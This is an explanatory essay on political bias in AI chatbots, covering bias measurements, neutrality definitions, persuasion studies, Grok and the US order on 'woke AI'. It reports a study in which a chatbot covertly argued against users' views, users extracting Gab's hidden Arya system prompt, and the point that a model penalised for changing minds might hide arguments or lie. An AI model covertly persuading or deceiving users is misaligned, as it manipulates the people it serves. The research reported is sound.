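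| System transparency | The developer documents the model's overall slant | The slant remains |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many chatbots with different slants compete | Users may face confusion and too much information |

DepolarizingGPT combines reasonable pluralism with output transparency, since it presents several views and labels each one. This has an advantage over either technique alone, because three labelled answers are easier to follow than one long answer full of competing views, a problem for which Fisher and colleagues mark pluralism down on clarity. But the word "reasonable" has the same problem as McIntosh's "responsible". The philosopher John Rawls, from whom Fisher and colleagues take the idea, deliberately left the term vague.

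By early 2025, ordinary chatbots often presented several political views, so a user who wanted to see both sides had less need of DepolarizingGPT than in 2023. Fisher and colleagues put political opinion questions to GPT-4o and had it classify its own answers. It labeled 99.3 percent of them as reasonable pluralism, but human checkers agreed with its labels on only 75 percent of a small sample, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

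Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, offers a definition that researchers could measure. They would show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly includes their view among others. The most neutral answer is the one that wins the same approval from every side, at the highest level that all of them can reach together. Stray calls this maximum equal approval. With invented figures for three possible answers to one question:

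| | Approval on the left | Approval on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 80% | 25% |
| Answer B | 50% | 50% |
| Answer C | 20% | 20% |

Answer B wins. Answer A has a slightly higher average, but only because it pleases one side. Answer C treats both sides equally but satisfies few people on either.

Stray bases the rule on equal respect for people, not on the idea that their opinions are equally good. He rejects the simpler goal of a chatbot that never changes anyone's mind. Developers could train one by penalising every shift in users' opinions, but this would reward it for hiding good arguments, or even lying, whenever the truth might persuade someone.

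Stray's rule has problems. Somebody must decide which groups count as sides, and he thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit. On the most bitterly disputed subjects, people tend to see even careful accounts as biased, so the best available answer might win only 20 percent approval from each side. An adversary could also cheat by making a fringe view look popular.

Still, his test would suit DepolarizingGPT well. Researchers could ask conservatives whether the right-wing answer represents them, ask progressives about the left-wing one, and ask both about the integrating answer. This would test the third answer much better than a political quiz, because it would measure whether each side finds its own values in it.

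### Whether chatbots change people's views

RightWingGPT was meant as a warning and DepolarizingGPT as a remedy, but both projects assume that a chatbot's answers affect what its users think. Nobody appears to have published a trial of DepolarizingGPT on users, so the evidence for that assumption has to come from studies of other chatbots.

The closest experiment to using LeftWingGPT or RightWingGPT alone was done at the University of Washington. Researchers had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from either ordinary ChatGPT or a version with a liberal or conservative bias. Members of both parties who used a biased version were more likely to lean towards its bias than people who used the ordinary one. Labels may not prevent this, as Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a model can sway people's political decisions even when they know it is biased.

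The evidence is less clear on whether chatbots persuade people without being told to. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024, by Yujin Potter and colleagues, in which talking about politics with several models made people of all political orientations more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. Aldahoul and colleagues, by contrast, found that a model persuaded people when told to argue for a side but had no detectable effect when it simply gave information. The instructions may explain the difference, because Potter's team asked its models to include their "own subjective thoughts", though not to persuade anyone.

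When a model is used to persuade, it can now beat very good human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched AI models against elite debaters, including four world champions, in text conversations about British policy. The models shifted people's agreement by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Their advantage seems to come from how much information they can supply. A model limited to human typing speed and message length only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

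People in such experiments agree to sit through an argument, which most chatbot users never do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

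Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument.

This weakens the most alarming form of the warning, that a hidden slant could quietly convert a chatbot's users, but does not refute it. The experiment covered one policy for eight weeks, while a commercial chatbot could lean the same way on every subject for years. A shift of 1 point could also decide a close election if it reached enough voters. But the best evidence so far is that such effects are small. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also finds no sign that the persuasive power measured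 in studies has carried over to the real world.

The same result complicates the case for DepolarizingGPT as a remedy. Someone who asks it a political question and reads the openly left, openly right and "integrating" answers is more like the people in the open conversation, so the answers may well have an effect. But the site reaches only people who look for it, and they are probably already more willing than most to hear the other side. The left and right answers may also cancel each other out, since each supplies arguments against the other.

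Rozado and McIntosh want people to stop vilifying their opponents, so changing opinions would not be enough. Argyle (2025) found that persuasive AI messages made some people's attitudes more moderate but had weaker and less consistent effects on democratic reciprocity, which concerns how people treat their political opponents. A trial of DepolarizingGPT would therefore have to measure hostility separately from policy views. It would also have to follow users long enough to see whether any change lasts.

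## How political slant shows in chatbots people use

Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot use a general-purpose one such as ChatGPT or Gemini, not one built to favor a political side. Rozado returned to these mainstream models in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*. Because critics had objected to forced-choice quizzes, he used quizzes as only one of four measures. He applied the measures to 20 chat models, six base models, and LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT, whose slants he had set himself. The two partisan models served as reference points, because a measure that gave similar results for both would be no use for judging ChatGPT.

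### Four measures and two reference points

The first measure compares wording. Rozado took remarks made in the US Congress from 2010 to 2022 and picked out 1,000 two-word phrases typical of each party. Democrats favour "gun violence" and "minimum wage", for example, while Republicans favour "illegal immigrants" and "religious freedom". He then had each model write policy recommendations on 27 topics and comments on 290 public figures, and counted the phrases. Each model's score was

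D(model, Democrats) − D(model, Republicans)

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of frequencies differ and equals 0 when they are identical. With invented divergences of 0.30 from the Democrats and 0.35 from the Republicans, a model would score −0.05, which is closer to the Democrats. All the chat models came out on the Democratic side. The base models did too, but by much less.

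Rozado checked the method on a million news articles from 48 outlets. The scores correlated at 0.80 with bias ratings from AllSides, a media-rating company, so the phrases do carry political information. But RightWingGPT scored only slightly Republican, while LeftWingGPT scored strongly Democratic. Rozado suggests that Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget". If he is right, the scale's zero is in the wrong place. A model midway between these two would score as Democratic, and some of the lean he found in ordinary chatbots would come from how common those phrases are in English.

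For the second measure, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini labelled the policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. For the third, it rated the tone of the comments on public figures as −1, 0 or +1. The chat models made mostly left-leaning recommendations and wrote more warmly about left-of-centre figures. The two partisan models came out on the intended sides both times, which shows that gpt-4o-mini can tell left from right, though it may still misplace the centre. The tone scores may also reflect facts rather than slant, because an accurate account of a politician's scandal will sound negative.

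The fourth measure used three political quizzes, each taken ten times. The chat models again scored left of centre on average, and the base models scored near the centre.

To combine the results of the four methods, Rozado converted each to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and took the mean. The least slanted chat model was Gemma 1.1 2B, a small Google model, followed by an early version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash were the most slanted after LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT. Rozado acknowledged that a different mix of methods might produce a different ranking, and the next large study produced a different ranking.

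### Ratings by the public

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College, with Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford, put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They asked Americans to judge the answers side by side, without the models' names. They collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

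Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. One such answer, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, called for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, but the Democrats' ratings are better evidence of a slant because people are less likely to notice a bias they share.

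The raters saw the least slant in Google's models and four times as much in OpenAI's. They rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning. Rozado, by contrast, had ranked Google's Gemini as the most slanted and Grok among the least. The two studies may have tested different versions, and they measured different things. Phrase counts and warmth towards politicians don't always match positions on issues. The evidence for a leftward slant is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any ranking of companies.

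When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people rated the answers as less slanted and of higher quality. Hall concedes that perceived slant is an imperfect guide, because an answer can be correct and still strike many people as biased.

### OpenAI's test of its own models

OpenAI also rejected multiple-choice quizzes as too narrow in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025). It wrote about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. For the US border, the neutral version is a question about security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative version is a complaint about an invasion.

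One of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5 thinking, graded the replies for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- stating political opinions as its own
- covering only one side
- refusing to engage without a good reason

Bias scores ran from 0 to 1, and lower was better. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 percent. Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative prompts did.

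OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real responses showed any sign of political bias. Most of what people ask ChatGPT has nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political (an invented figure), 0.01 percent of all responses would be 10 percent of the political ones.

The prompts are more realistic than a quiz, but OpenAI chose them, defined the faults and built the grader. It also sells the models that did well, which gives it a commercial interest in a low score, so tests it did not design deserve more weight.

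### Two tests in 2026 that seem to disagree

In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), The Washington Post put the Stanford and Dartmouth questions to six models and asked for answers of no more than 30 words. A reporter marked each answer as containing left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments 70 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 43 percent and Grok 4.3 40 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93 percent of the time. It was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for resources, so not everyone will think its balance is a good thing.

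OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results. The Post, which has a content partnership with OpenAI, had asked each question five more times and found that the shares stayed fairly stable. Anthropic objected that its model, Claude, usually has more room to give context.

By contrast, a Swedish team found no clear preference for any party when it tested six models shortly before Sweden's September election (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*). The team included Röttger, who had led the "spinning arrow" critique of political quizzes. They combined 107 policy proposals, mostly from Swedish online voting guides, with 77 writing tasks such as speeches, policy briefs and social media posts. Each combination had a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable version, for a total of 148,302 requests across the six models.

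Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the texts on a five-point scale from +2 (wholly in favour of the proposal) to −2 (wholly against it), or marked them as refusals. The team had not finished checking Gemini's labels against human ones. On the neutral requests, OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced or descriptive text on 77 of the 107 issues, far more than any other model. In the other test, an OpenAI model was the most one-sided.

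| | Washington Post | Bruinsma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer a question in up to 30 words | Write a longer text, up to 1,024 tokens |
| Setting | US issues, in English | Swedish issues, in Swedish |
| OpenAI model | GPT-5.5 | GPT Chat Latest |
| Google model | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Anthropic model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| In both tests | Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
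| Judge | A reporter | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Meaning of the middle | Arguments from both sides | No party clearly closer than the others |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was in both tests. It leaned heavily left on the American questions but showed no significant party preference on the Swedish ones, so different versions cannot be the whole explanation.

The 30-word limit probably matters because it leaves little room for a second side, though Gemini usually included one. A tight limit may show which argument a model produces first, while a longer text lets it add the other.

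Whether an answer counts as left-wing also depends on the country. Support for single-payer healthcare is left-wing in the United States but ordinary in Sweden, where parties of the right also accept publicly funded care. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that an earlier American study with a similar design found all its models closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Comparing that study with theirs comes closest to changing the country while keeping the task the same.

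Sweden's political centre only partly explains why the models landed near the middle. The voting guides gave every party a score of −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each proposal, and the team measured a model's distance from a party as the average gap between their scores. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text on every proposal would always score 0, so its distance from each party would be between 1 and 2, and it would be nearest to the party with the mildest views. The measured distances all fell between 1.45 and 1.92. All six models were nearest to the centre-left Social Democrats, though by margins too small to be statistically significant. This may reflect the strength of the party's positions as much as their direction.

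A model can also appear centrist by agreeing with both left-wing and right-wing proposals. The paper's example of a neutral request asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites support. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals, and for 38 of them, more than half of DeepSeek's texts were wholly in favour. The Swedish result is good evidence that the models do not favour one party, but weaker evidence that each text a voter receives will be balanced.

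Researchers in Denmark used a more quiz-like task, asking models to take positions on statements from Danish candidate tests. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), they concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice. Danish politics resembles Swedish politics more than American politics, so the choice of task probably explains part of the disagreement.

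### Partisan chatbots and the case of Grok

In his four-method study, Rozado predicted that better open models and cheaper fine-tuning would make it easier to build chatbots for particular ideologies, moral outlooks and religions. He worried that people would choose the ones that confirmed their beliefs. Conservative chatbots already existed by then, and they could also be made by methods other than fine-tuning.

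The search company Tusk launched the chatbot GIPPR in 2023. It ran on OpenAI's technology and shut down when OpenAI withdrew access. It is unclear whether Tusk had fine-tuned a model or only given it instructions. Gab, a right-wing social network, steered its chatbot Arya at least partly through a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company places before a conversation. In 2024, users got Arya to reveal its prompt, which included an instruction to believe that climate change is a scam.

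In the Post's test, Arya gave only left-leaning arguments in half its answers, although Gab advertises it as "built with Christian values and conservative principles". This may be because the Post reached the models through a developer connection and supplied its own system prompt. If most of Arya's conservatism comes from Gab's prompt, the test may have measured the underlying model without that prompt. RightWingGPT's slant was in its weights, so changing the prompt would not have removed it.

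The same caution applies to every model in the Post's test and the Swedish test, which also used a developer connection. Neither test included a user's earlier conversations or the instructions that companies add in their own apps.

Grok is the clearest case of a widely used chatbot whose political slant has changed. Mowshowitz noted that Grok's "fun mode" was more liberal than the typical model in Rozado's early tests, despite Musk's promises of an "anti-woke" chatbot. Americans still rated xAI's models as clearly left-leaning in the Stanford and Dartmouth study. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* later described quiz tests of seven chatbots, in which only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted.

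By 2026 Grok's answers were mixed. In the Post's test, it gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave left-only answers more often than right-leaning ones. In the Swedish test, it scored almost equally far from the Social Democrats and the main centre-right party, the Moderates. It differed clearly from the other models on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.22, while the other five models averaged −0.03.

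Grok also wrote in favour of proposals more readily than the others, so some of its support for harsh measures may come from a general tendency to agree. That tendency cannot explain its answers on gender, which were more conservative than the others' whether that meant opposing a proposal or supporting it. Grok scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, against an average of +0.83 for the others, and +1.92 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, against +0.79. The Post's test found the same exception in American English, where Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights.

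xAI has made public only part of how it produced this. It has published system prompts for Grok, and one from July 2025 included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages. But instructions in the app should not affect tests that bypass it, so the views on gender probably come from training. The Decoder takes their match with Musk's opinions as a sign of deliberate intervention. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, also sees Musk's values in Grok's texts, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Both readings are plausible, though training on many posts from Musk's social network X might have a similar effect without anyone choosing the positions one by one.

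### The US order against "woke AI"

Conservatives complain that developers have built left-wing views into products that millions of people rely on for information. David Bozell, president of the right-leaning Media Research Center, told Fox News that chatbots are "the next phase of media bias". In July 2025, President Trump made the complaint official in an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's Founding Fathers.

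The order applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful when users ask for facts, and they must be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt or evaluation results.

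The word "intentionally" matters because most of the evidence for a leftward slant concerns what models write, and Rozado himself doubts that it proves intent. An openly labelled RightWingGPT, whose slant is deliberate, might therefore fit the disclosure exception better than a chatbot that leans left by accident and says it has no politics. But the order also demands neutral tools, which supports the opposite conclusion, and it gives no test for deciding between the two.

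The guidance that followed did not supply one either. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies to collect documents about how a model works and how people should use it, and to give users a way to report biased answers. For riskier uses, agencies can ask for the vendor's own bias tests. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

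The order remains in force, but agencies are applying it differently. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected to a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final version, which took effect on 19 October 2026, drops the ban on partisan judgments and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles", and calls for "reasonable efforts" from vendors to make models accurate and objective, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The Pentagon has stayed closer to the original. Under a memo of 20 October, compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and buyers get template language for enforcing both principles, Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on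 AI procurements*.

Even under the softer clause, officials may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of their choosing, and may suspend its use at any time. These powers worry the order's critics. Brookings warned that people would trust chatbots less if developers made them more conservative to please the administration. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall objected that the administration had not explained how to measure ideological bias or how to avoid censorship.

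Hall's objection is serious, because his own research supports the conservative complaint that the models lean left. The conflicting results for OpenAI's models make it harder to dismiss. Without an agreed measure, a vendor could cite OpenAI's evaluation as proof of neutrality, an official who wanted to drop the product could cite the Post's, and whoever chose the test would effectively make the decision.
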